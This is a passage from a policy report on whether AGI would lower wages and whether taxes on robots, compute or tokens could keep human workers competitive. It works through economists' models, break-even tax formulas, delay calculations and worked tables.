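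Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo. They point out that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas we are starting from partial automation. His proof starts from an economy with no compute, but today's workers already use a good deal of it, so the proof doesn't show that they would earn more than they do now. They also cite research by David Autor and Thompson, which found that wages fell when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

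Restrepo identifies the most important assumption, which is that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs another scarce resource, people in the no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it.

### Land and energy

Suppose only $40 of the $50 basket of goods paid for other people's work, and the other $10 paid for land, energy and materials. AI makes the work cheaper, but the land, energy and materials still cost $10.

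| Compute cost of matching an hour of work | Share of the basket an hour's pay buys if only work is scarce | Price of the basket if $10 of it is land, energy and materials | Share of that basket an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $50.00 | 100% |
| $2 | 100% | $11.60 | 17% |
| 2 cents | 100% | $10.02 | 0.2% |

If data centres also bid up the price of land and power, the last column would be worse.

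Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on the inevitability of automation, makes this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula for output:

output = T × L^a × K^b × W^c

T stands for technology, L for labour, K for capital and W for land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1. Barnett counts AI systems that can fully replace people as labour, so building many of them is like a huge rise in population. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

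If L and K both grow while W stays fixed, the wage falls because each worker has less land to work with. It falls further the larger the exponent on land, which is the share of all income that landowners receive. Suppose labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. If the exponent is 0.1, the wage falls to 1000^(−0.1), or about half, of its original level. If the exponent is 0.3, it falls to about an eighth. Better technology raises the wage, and in the first case a doubling of T would cancel the fall.

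Barnett accepts that technological progress might keep wages from falling for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. He thinks it cannot do so forever, because physics limits what anyone can invent. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI would lower wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

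In those days wages had a floor, because people who could not feed themselves died and the supply of labour shrank. Barnett expects the new floor to be the cost of running an AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person. A large enough population of AIs could also raise the price of land until a person's wages no longer bought enough food.

He guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and about a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He has already allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. The argument from physical limits gives good reason to expect a fall eventually, but 30,000 years is much longer than the time left until 2125. For wages to fall that far by 2125, inventions would have to run out within about a century, or land and energy would have to become much more important than they are now. An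 intelligence explosion might make inventions run out sooner by speeding up the remaining discoveries.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell (2025) tries to work out which assumptions lead to which result. He agrees that wages reliably fall if AI is a near-perfect substitute for people and some natural resource is in short supply. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions. Without the shortage, Trammell finds that wages could rise or fall.

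Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity could do a day's work, power companies could charge a lot for it. He thinks people often overlook this when they ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He also notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, so a shortage of them probably has only a weak effect on wages for now. But he says wages could also fall if machines that work alone improve faster than tools that help people, because investors would put their money into the machines and leave workers with less and less equipment.

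*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finishes. Wages keep rising in this scenario if production does not depend on a fixed resource. If it does, wages peak after about ten years, even when the resource's share of output is only a tenth. Without the fixed resource, and with AI automating research as well, wages grow explosively. Korinek and Suh expect both fixed resources and automated research to matter in reality, with fixed resources eventually holding back research too, but they do not model the two together.

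### The assumptions that decide between them

In both Restrepo's and Barnett's accounts, AI can do all the work, and people earn no more than it would cost to replace them with AI. But they reach different conclusions about living standards because they disagree about what would be scarce.

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. Smith argues that the shortage is specific to AI, because the cost of a chip factory has long doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Data-centre costs fit his view, since power is a small part of the total. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

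The shortage might last for some time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then do 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing as the computers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If all computing grew that fast, it would catch up with human brains in roughly 10 to 13 years. Thompson and colleagues doubt that growth can continue at past rates, because the features on chips are approaching the size of atoms.

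However, scarce compute protects wages only if AI needs a lot of it to match a person. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research judgement, an AI attempt already cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's. Self-improving software could lower that ratio much further without any new chips. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in many computer-vision tasks, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. If that cost fell 13-fold every year, people would remain cheaper for only a few years.

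Land and energy matter less if AI can increase their supply or use less of them. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. After criticism that he sounded certain good jobs would survive, Smith stressed in a 2026 introduction to his essay that this depends on land and energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, he writes, but motor vehicles still replaced them because the urban land and human care that horses needed were worth more elsewhere. He wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

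A collapse in wages need not make people poor if they have another source of income. Restrepo points out that if land or energy did become the limit, total income from wages and those resources would still be higher than before AGI, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Barnett is also fairly optimistic about human welfare, because he expects people to live on investments, government support and charity.

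That "we" means humanity as a whole, but ownership is very uneven. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. A rise in land prices could enrich someone who owned farmland near a new data centre while leaving a tenant unable to buy food. Mowshowitz writes that people without capital would depend on redistribution or charity, and that in such a rich world a very small tax would be enough to support them. Taxes on capital could pay for this support, although they might also reduce any remaining wages.

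## How large a tax must be to change the choice between a worker and a machine

A tax on machines saves a job only if it makes the machine cost the firm more than the worker does. The fourth premise of the argument is that no plausible tax could do this. We can test that premise by calculating how large the tax would have to be. The formulas and worked examples below are this report's own, but some of the inputs come from published work.

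### Whether the US tax code already favours machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) estimates that taxes take 25.5 percent of what American employers spend on labour. This figure combines the 15.3 percent payroll tax, the income tax of about 10 percent that most workers pay, and part of the cost of benefits, because the paper assumes that workers value a dollar of benefits at only 65 cents. Including the public support that people lose when they take a job raises the figure to 33.5 percent. The paper estimates that the tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives 25.5 and 5 percent as today's rates.

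Critics at the Cato Institute and the Tax Foundation object to how this comparison treats the timing of deductions, the burden of payroll tax and the taxes that investors pay.

The tax on a machine depends on when the firm can deduct its cost. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a machine that will bring in $105 next year, when it could have earned 5 percent elsewhere. The $5 is a normal return, the profit just enough to make the investment worthwhile. With a 21 percent tax on profits, deducting the machine immediately saves the firm $21, and it owes $22.05 on next year's income. At 5 percent interest, $21 now is worth $22.05 next year, so the firm pays no tax overall. If it had to wait a year for the deduction, it would pay a net $1.05, or 21 percent of its $5 return.

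Watson says in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that immediate deduction of investment gives capital and labour "parity", because firms can already deduct wages at once. But Watson's argument also partly supports the other side, because a machine that only just breaks even then bears almost no corporate tax.

Michel says the low rate on equipment is largely an artefact of timing. Eric Zwick, in a comment published with the 2020 paper, makes the narrower criticism that the estimate relies on the taxes the government actually collected, which fall when firms take large early deductions and rise again later. Zwick still thinks it fairly uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital has fallen.

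*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), an ITEP brief, compares a $500,000 machine with $500,000 of wages and discusses making firms deduct a machine's cost gradually as it wears out. If a firm had to deduct the $500,000 evenly over ten years, the machine would cost about 5 percent more after tax, at 5 percent interest. The government would gain little revenue in the long run. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) estimates that a bill to deny immediate deduction to many AI data centres would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036.

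Michel objects that workers mostly bear payroll tax through lower take-home pay. Most of the 25.5 percent is tax on the worker's pay, and that tax matters to a firm only if it raises the firm's costs.

Michel also argues that the government taxes the return on capital twice. A company pays 21 percent on its profits, and a shareholder then pays up to 23.8 percent on what remains. The combined top rate is about 40 percent, close to the top federal rate of 40.8 percent on wages. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, adds that the average rates on labour and capital are both close to half the top rate.

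Acemoglu and colleagues do count taxes on investors. They find that American households and nonprofits directly owned only 37 percent of corporate shares in 2018, and assume that the rest sat in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. People who hold shares until they die can also escape tax on the gains. The 40 percent rate therefore applies to some shareholders but overstates what many others pay. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, who describe capital income as "already taxed more lightly than labor".

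The tax code probably favours machines where pay cannot fall to offset payroll tax, or where firms borrow to buy the machines. But the advantage is likely to be smaller than the gap between 25.5 and 5 percent.

### Proposals for equal treatment

Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, argue that the tax system should be neutral between people and machines, so that a firm automates only if this is more efficient before tax. They suggest several ways to achieve this:

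- refusing tax deductions for machines that replace workers
- an automation tax modelled on unemployment insurance
- tax breaks for employing people
- a company version of the tax that self-employed people pay
- a higher corporate tax rate

They also want to replace the revenue that governments lose when machines take over jobs. This is a separate aim, because a neutral tax system could still collect less money.

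Leicht and Ball (*Betting on Humans*, 2026) propose moving some of the tax burden from payrolls to investment in AI, without raising total revenue. They want employers who keep many workers and equip them with AI to pay about as much tax as they do now. They say nobody can know whether people will remain competitive, and that it would be "deeply regrettable" if people could compete on equal terms but lost their jobs because of old tax rules. This is a good reason to remove the tax bias against workers, even for someone who expects machines to outcompete them. But equal tax treatment only helps workers who are already close to competitive.

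In *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026), Carter Price, a mathematician at the research organisation RAND, proposes replacing the employer's payroll tax with a flat tax on business revenue and an extra tax on high profits per worker. A company that makes $1 million in profit with 100 employees earns $10,000 per worker. If it lays off 90 of them and keeps the same profit, it earns $100,000 per worker and moves into a higher bracket. Price accepts that AI might be so efficient that some companies would replace their workers anyway.

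### The break-even tax

The break-even tax is the tax rate on AI at which a firm is indifferent between a person and a machine. Let w be the worker's hourly wage and s the employer's payroll tax rate. Let c be the cost of having a machine do an hour's worth of the same work equally well, and t the tax rate on the machine. The worker costs the firm w(1 + s), and the machine costs it c(1 + t). Setting these equal gives:

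t = w(1 + s) / c − 1

The fraction is the cost gap, so the break-even tax is that gap minus one. A worker paid $30 an hour costs the firm $32.30 with payroll tax at 7.65 percent.

| Machine's cost for an hour's worth of work | Cost gap | Break-even tax |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 1.08 | 8% |
| $25 | 1.29 | 29% |
| $10 | 3.2 | 223% |
| $3 | 10.8 | 977% |
| 2 cents | 1,615 | about 161,000% |

Abolishing the employer's payroll tax would cut the worker's cost from $32.30 to $30, so it would change the firm's choice only if the machine costs between $30 and $32.30. If workers then won a raise of $2.30, their cost would return to $32.30 and the firm's choice would not change.

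Suppose the disputed 25.5 percent is correct, the government abolishes every tax on labour, and employers keep the entire saving. The worker would then cost $24.06, and a machine at $24 would still be cheaper. So the present taxes on labour can change the choice only where a machine costs at least about three quarters as much as the worker.

Current proposals to tax AI are small on this scale:

- **Taxing data centres' receipts.** Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data-centre operators in the "low single digits". Lautz and colleagues warn that a 4 percent tax on receipts can take 40 percent of a firm's net income, or even 200 percent if its costs are high. That could matter a great deal to the operator. But if the operator passes the whole tax on, the customer pays only about 4 percent more.
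- **Taxing electricity.** A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt site running constantly would pay about $88 million a year. Using Epoch AI's figures for building and running such a site, and spreading the building cost over five to ten years, this adds between 1 and 2 percent to its costs.
- **Taxing the return on machines.** Acemoglu and colleagues would ideally tax capital at about 27 percent. Such a tax falls only on the owner's return, which is a small part of what a machine costs to use. They put equipment's yearly loss of value at 13.9 percent and the return that shareholders require at about 4.4 percent. Raising the tax from 5 to 27 percent would then make equipment about 7 percent more expensive to use.
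- **Payroll tax for machines.** Gates wants a firm to pay the same FICA tax on a unit of work whoever does it. For our worker, both halves of the tax come to $4.59 an hour.

| Change in tax | Range of machine costs in which the firm would now keep the $30 worker |
|---|---|
| One cent per kilowatt-hour, at most 2% | $31.66 to $32.30 |
| 4% tax on data centres' receipts | $31.00 to $32.30 |
| Ten-year deduction instead of immediate | $30.75 to $32.30 |
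| Tax on the return raised from 5% to 27% | $30.09 to $32.30 |
| Employer's payroll tax abolished | $30.00 to $32.30 |
| $4.59 an hour on the machine | $27.71 to $32.30 |
| 100% tax on the machine's cost | $16.15 to $32.30 |

A tax on profits per worker needs a different calculation, because it takes a share of what the firm gains by automating. Suppose Price's company paid the 90 workers it dismissed $30 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, with no payroll tax, and paid 21 percent tax on its $1 million profit. If machines do the work for $29 an hour and prices stay the same, a 33 percent tax on the larger profit would remove the gain. If machines do it for $3 an hour, the rate would have to be 87 percent.

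### How long a tax delays the change

The table shows a single moment, and machine costs keep changing. Suppose the cost of the machine falls by a factor of g every year, so that g is 2 if it halves. Without a tax, the firm switches when c falls to w(1 + s). With a tax, it waits until c has fallen by a further factor of 1 + t, which takes:

delay = ln(1 + t) / ln(g) years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The wage does not appear in the formula, so the tax delays the switch by the same amount in every job where machine costs fall at the same pace.

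| Machine's cost each year | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax | Delay from a 1,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold | 2 weeks | 3 months | 11 months |
| Falls threefold | 1 month | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Halves | 7 weeks | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Falls 10% | 11 months | 6.6 years | 23 years |
| Falls 1% | 9.5 years | 69 years | over 200 years |

Raising the tax from 100 to 1,000 percent makes the delay only about three and a half times as long. How fast the cost falls matters much more. A tax could also slow the fall in cost if it discouraged research, but one country's tax would have little effect on progress elsewhere.

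The 13-fold figure is the yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The cost of replacing a worker will probably fall more slowly, because it includes more than compute. For example, if a job needs $20 of compute an hour and a person who checks the AI's work for $10, making compute 13 times cheaper each year would cut the total from $30 to $11.54 in the first year, a factor of 2.6. In the second year it would fall only to $10.12, and after that it would hardly change.

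This also makes a tax on tokens or compute less effective. By the second year, compute for this job costs 12 cents an hour, so a 100 percent token tax raises the total cost by about 1 percent. The tax would have to be about 18,700 percent to make the $30-an-hour worker competitive again.

The cost of replacing a worker can also fall suddenly. If the AI became reliable enough to need no checking, the cost in this example would drop from $10.12 to 12 cents. An ordinary tax would then delay automation only slightly, even if costs had been falling slowly until then.

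### Where a tax still changes the choice

Taxes matter most where a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", because it displaces workers without saving much money. If Congress left its other taxes alone, their preferred automation tax would be 10.15 percent. Firms would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. To replace our $32.30 worker, the machine would have to cost less than about $29. In their model, the tax raises employment by 1.14 percent and lowers output by only 0.1 percent.

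That result depends on a machine replacing a person in each task, but firms also buy machines that make their workers more useful. Zwick cites research comparing American counties, which found that investment rose more and employment was 2 percent higher where businesses gained more from faster tax deductions. Another study he cites found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. A tax on equipment could therefore protect some jobs where a worker and a machine cost about the same, and eliminate others.

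Physical work is another exception, at least for now. Abbott and Bogenschneider quote a former head of McDonald's USA, who said a $35,000 robotic arm was cheaper than an inefficient employee bagging fries for $15 an hour. A full-time worker on that wage costs about $32,300 a year, including payroll tax. If the arm lasted five years, needed no upkeep and did the whole job, it would cost $7,000 a year, and the break-even tax would be about 360 percent. If installation, repairs and human help added $20,000 a year, the break-even tax would fall to about 20 percent.

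Physical machines have also become cheaper far more slowly than AI. In the official price data that Acemoglu and colleagues use, equipment got about 1 percent cheaper each year between 1981 and 2017. At that pace, a 100 percent tax would delay a switch to machines by 69 years, or by about 23 years if wages also rose by 2 percent a year. The data cover all kinds of equipment, and robots could get cheaper much faster, especially if AI improved their design. Bill Gates thinks physical robots still lag behind AI systems but that people underestimate how fast humanoid robots are developing, according to the Indonesian news report *Bill Gates Usulkan Perusahaan yang Mengganti Pekerja dengan Robot Tetap Membayar Pajak* (2026).

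So far the worker's wage has stayed at $30. If wages can fall, a person can keep a job by accepting whatever makes the two costs equal, and the break-even formula turns into a limit on pay:

highest wage = c(1 + t) / (1 + s)

The compute ceiling on wages rises in proportion to 1 + t, where t is the tax rate. If the machine costs $3, the ceiling is $2.79 an hour without a tax and $5.57 with a 100 percent tax, so even a small tax on AI affects what people can earn. But the tax also raises the price of everything AI makes, so the higher wage mainly helps workers buy other things, such as land. If the machine costs 2 cents, a 100 percent tax raises the ceiling from about 2 cents to about 4 cents, which is still too little to live on.

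A fixed charge for each hour's worth of work can keep pay much higher. Suppose the government keeps Gates's tax at $4.59 an hour while the machine's own cost falls to 2 cents. The machine would then cost the firm $4.61 an hour, and a person could earn up to $4.28. In the earlier example, $10 of the $50 basket of goods pays for land, energy and materials. If the prices of those inputs stayed the same, an hour's pay would buy roughly 30 percent of the basket instead of 0.2 percent.

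That charge is a tax of about 23,000 percent on the machine's cost, which almost anyone would call implausible, yet it equals the payroll tax that Americans already pay on a $30 wage. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends partly on how a government writes the tax. A fixed charge could keep some people employable at very low pay, but it would also make the machines' output far more expensive than necessary.

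## Taxes meant to slow automation

A government could also tax AI to slow automation. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, has called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the same tax because "we need to try and preserve jobs", according to Moneywise. PYMNTS reports that he would give the revenue directly to the public. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, prefers a tax on tokens, which he writes in The American Prospect would slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists housing construction, child care and elder care among the work it would fund.

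One economic model supports all these plans on the premise that competition forces firms to automate, though that premise might seem to count against them.

### Why competing firms may automate too much

Workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the worker has less to spend, and every firm loses some sales. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that the firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only its own share of the lost sales. With N equal firms, each automates this fraction of its tasks:

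fraction automated = (s − τ − ℓ/N) / k

Here s is the saving from automating a task, ℓ is the total sales that all firms lose as a result, and τ is a tax on each automated task. The number k measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it.

Suppose there are ten firms, s is $10, ℓ is $6 and k is $20. Each firm counts only 60 cents of the $6 loss, so it automates 47 percent of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the full $6, automate 20 percent and earn more. A tax of $5.40 per automated task, the part of the loss that each firm ignores, would also reduce automation to 20 percent.

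But if the saving per task rises to $30, with the other numbers unchanged, even firms acting together would automate everything, so the corrective tax would change nothing. The model therefore supports a tax when machines are somewhat cheaper than people, but not when they are far cheaper. The government would also have to observe how much each firm automates, which Falk and Tsoukalas accept is difficult.

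### What the taxes fall on and how firms could avoid them

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts the possible taxes by who would pay them. Employers would pay a robot tax, data-centre operators would pay most taxes on computing hardware, and AI companies and their business customers would pay a token tax.

A robot tax most directly targets what its supporters dislike, machines taking people's jobs, but it requires a definition of a robot. A sceptic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" South Korea's well-known "robot tax" avoided this problem because it was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

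Another approach is to charge firms that lay off workers and switch to machines. Bogenschneider, in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, rates 11 tax designs and thinks firms would find this one hard to avoid. That seems right for established companies. But a start-up that never employed anyone would have nobody to lay off, and Gates expects start-ups to automate first if older companies hold back.

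A compute tax falls on AI chips or on the hours for which they run. Governments can find large data centres easily, but they would have to separate AI from everything else that chips do, such as rendering video games. Firms could also reduce their tax by running their AI in another country or using less compute. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes the code for a website, and an improved version that writes the same code with half the computation. The tax on the website halves, although the AI displaces just as much human work. An intelligence explosion in software would bring such improvements very quickly, so a compute tax would weaken just when its supporters most wanted it to work.

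Irwin and colleagues therefore prefer a token tax, which an AI company would pay as a percentage of what it bills for tokens. Better software does not change the amount of text, but it usually lowers the price of a token, and the tax on each token falls with it.

The tax office doesn't know how many tokens the company processed. The company could split the same text into fewer tokens, leave out the hidden tokens a model uses for reasoning, or secretly switch to a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback. They concede that nobody has solved the technical problems with either method, so for now auditors would need access to the models. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines doesn't buy tokens, so they suggest an international register of advanced chips to detect such firms.

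### The case against taxing inputs

Economists' main objection to all three taxes comes from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things firms use to make other things, even if every other tax also does some harm. It should let firms produce as cheaply as they can and tax the final goods instead.

Suppose a design firm can draw up plans for a machine part with $100 of compute or $105 of an engineer's time. It sells the plans to a factory, which sells the part to the public. Without a tax, the firm uses compute. A 10 percent compute tax raises that cost to $110, so the firm hires the engineer. The plans now cost $5 more to make, the factory's customers pay the difference, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed the finished part instead, the firm would still use compute, and the government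 could spend part of the revenue on the engineer.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that costs compound along the supply chain, and that a 10 percent tariff on car parts becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. That happens only if the government taxes the same parts repeatedly, for example each time they cross a border. A 10 percent tax charged once on each hour of chip time could not raise a product's cost by more than 10 percent, even if compute were its only input. But a token tax could compound, because one AI service may buy tokens from another and then bill for its own.

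Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They accept a tax on tokens that consumers buy but would exempt businesses. Lockwood would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign, according to TaxProf Blog's extract from a June 2026 *New York Times* column. Irwin and colleagues want the same exemption. The exemption is sensible if the aim is revenue, but an employer who replaces staff with AI is a business user, so the token tax that economists like best would do almost nothing to slow automation.

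### Models in which taxing automation is optimal

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government has enough separate taxes to influence every relative price, so it must be able to tax different kinds of workers at different rates even when they earn the same amount. Real governments mostly see what people earn, and cannot tell how hard each person had to work to earn it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) base their argument in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* on this. Their model has routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $60. If the government generously supports people on a routine worker's income, the engineer can earn that income in a third of the time and collect the support too. This limits how much the government can give.

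A robot tax raises routine workers' pay and lowers engineers' pay. Engineers then have less reason to cut their hours to claim support meant for routine workers, so the government can offer more of it. A small tax reduces output very little, because it only deters firms from buying robots that were barely worth having. In the model, some robot tax is therefore always worthwhile, as long as people still do part of the routine work and the government wants to help them.

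In the full version, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. The best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the decade from 2028 and 0.6 percent in the decade from 2038. After that it is zero, because everyone who chose a routine job before robots were introduced has retired. Guerreiro and colleagues estimate that the actual rate was 1.8 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

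These taxes are small. By the delay formula, a 5.1 percent tax postpones a firm's switch to machines by about four weeks if machine costs halve every year, and by about five years if they fall 1 percent a year. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that in every later decade the government would be tempted to break its promise and tax robots again to help whoever was then in routine work, but that would weaken young people's reasons to train for something else.

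Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, apply similar reasoning to cognitive and manual workers. They assume that AI lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, and that traditional capital, such as machines and buildings, raises it. At first cognitive workers earn more, and the government worries that they will work less and claim support meant for manual workers. AI narrows the pay gap, so the government should subsidise AI.

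The advice reverses once AI has reduced cognitive pay so much that office workers start to consider manual jobs. The government now wants to support cognitive workers, but the better-paid manual workers might claim that support, and more AI makes this problem worse. The government should therefore tax AI and subsidise manual work. This result gives a rule for when to start the tax but no estimate of its rate. Workers in the model can't switch types, so office workers' wish for manual jobs is a sign of the turning point and doesn't cause it.

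Both arguments for a tax depend on people having work. In the simple version of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the best robot tax is zero once robots do all the routine work, since the tax would reduce output without raising anyone's pay. In Growiec and colleagues' formula, the term that justifies the tax is multiplied by hours worked, so it is also zero if nobody works. If AI made all human labour uncompetitive, the best policy in these models would be to let automation proceed and help people in some other way.

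### Albrecht and his critics

Albrecht, the chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, doesn't deny that a compute tax would slow automation, but he thinks this would appeal only to people who want less AI. Besides the argument about inputs, he relies on a result from the mid-1980s that governments should not tax capital in the long run. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so a tax on data centres leads to fewer data centres, and workers with worse tools earn less. He compares a compute tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands, and would instead make ladders cheap and "tax the coconuts".

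He also suggests that compute might deserve a subsidy, because firms that use it teach others how to use it well, though he says he is sceptical of such arguments. And he doubts the tax would raise much. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so raising a lot of money from a small base would do a great deal of damage.

The coconut argument holds while people still climb the trees. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that advanced AI and robots undermine the usual view that taxing capital hurts workers. The *New York Times* column reports Albrecht's reply that the usual view holds as long as robots haven't completely taken over, which leaves open the case in which they have. In that case, a tax on machines could raise the most that a person can charge, as the wage formula in the previous section shows, but everything the machines make would cost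 more.

The blogger Bayesian Investor raises a different objection, that Albrecht describes the best tax for normal times. A sudden loss of jobs could cut tax revenue so fast that the government faces a debt crisis. The blogger's plan already includes a 30 percent value-added tax, a 2 percent tax on land value and a 35 percent corporate tax, and still falls about a trillion dollars short. Bayesian Investor argues that a temporary compute tax would help close the gap, and calls slowing the robots a "minor bonus".

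This is a reasonable defence of an inefficient tax in an emergency, but it works only if the tax raises a lot of money. Albrecht quotes Anton Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously but thinks a compute tax "would not really make a significant impact".

### Slowing AI or raising money

According to the Tax Policy Center, a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

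For any single job, a tax on automation can either keep the worker employed or raise revenue, but not both, because a firm that keeps the worker pays no tax on the machine. Across the whole economy, the tax can do some of both. Suppose there are 100 jobs in which a worker costs $32.30 an hour, and AI could do 50 of them for $25 an hour and the other 50 for $3.

| Tax on AI | Jobs people keep | Revenue per hour |
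|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | $140 |
| 50% | 50 | $75 |
| 900% | 50 | $1,350 |
| 1,000% | 100 | $0 |

Raising the tax from 10 to 50 percent saves half the jobs and nearly halves the revenue. A 900 percent tax saves jobs and also raises a great deal of money, because it takes most of what firms gain from automating the cheaper half of the jobs. But a tax that high would give firms a very strong incentive to evade it.

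If AI could do all 100 jobs for 2 cents an hour each, the 900 percent tax would save none of them and raise $18 an hour. It would raise much more only if firms used vastly more AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do everything, software will be abundant and nearly all income will go to the owners of compute and robots. A token tax would then matter very little, but a tax on the hardware could still raise money.

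### Whether AI would move abroad

A tax that covers every firm in one country does not cover firms elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that an American compute tax would push investment and innovation overseas. Albrecht expects training runs to move to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. Irwin and colleagues cite research finding that inventors tend to move to countries with lower tax rates.

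Bogenschneider thinks economists have this backwards. He says nearly all the evidence shows capital moving into high-tax countries, with Ireland and Singapore as exceptions. He thinks this happens because a company can deduct the cost of its machines from its taxable profit, and the deduction is worth more where the tax rate is higher. A profitable firm that builds an automated factory in South Korea gets a valuable deduction, but in Panama the deduction would be worth almost nothing. The firm can then shift the factory's later profits to a low-tax country by adjusting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other.

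His evidence is mostly that rich countries have both high taxes and a lot of capital. They also have skilled workers, courts and customers, so we can't tell from this what a higher tax would do. His explanation is about taxes on profit, whereas a tax on each robot or hour of compute adds to the cost of operating in a country, and a deduction would return only part of it.

How easily firms could escape a tax on automation depends on what the government taxes. Data centres can serve customers from another country, although Bayesian Investor notes that they take years to move and that distance slows their responses. Irwin and colleagues would charge the token tax where the customer is, so moving the data centre would not avoid it. A robot that cleans a Chicago hospital has to stay there, but a factory can move abroad and export its products back. A tax on AI used at home would make the foreign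 factory's goods relatively cheaper.

Irwin and colleagues also point out that most of the AI supply chain is in the United States and China, which could use their power to block smaller countries' taxes. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group as large as the European Union could resist such pressure.

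### A tax that works like a ban

The same concentration would make an agreement easier to enforce. If the main AI powers all charged the same high tax, a firm could not avoid it by moving from one to another, and it would struggle to get enough advanced chips anywhere else. At a high enough rate, firms would stop buying the machines, so the tax would have the same effect as a ban.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan of this kind, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than in the scenario where they don't. According to the rules quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the plan, participating countries confine AI-run industry to special zones that they monitor, and let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. They auction permits, and in 2032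 the United States allows 80 million robots, at about $200,000 a permit.

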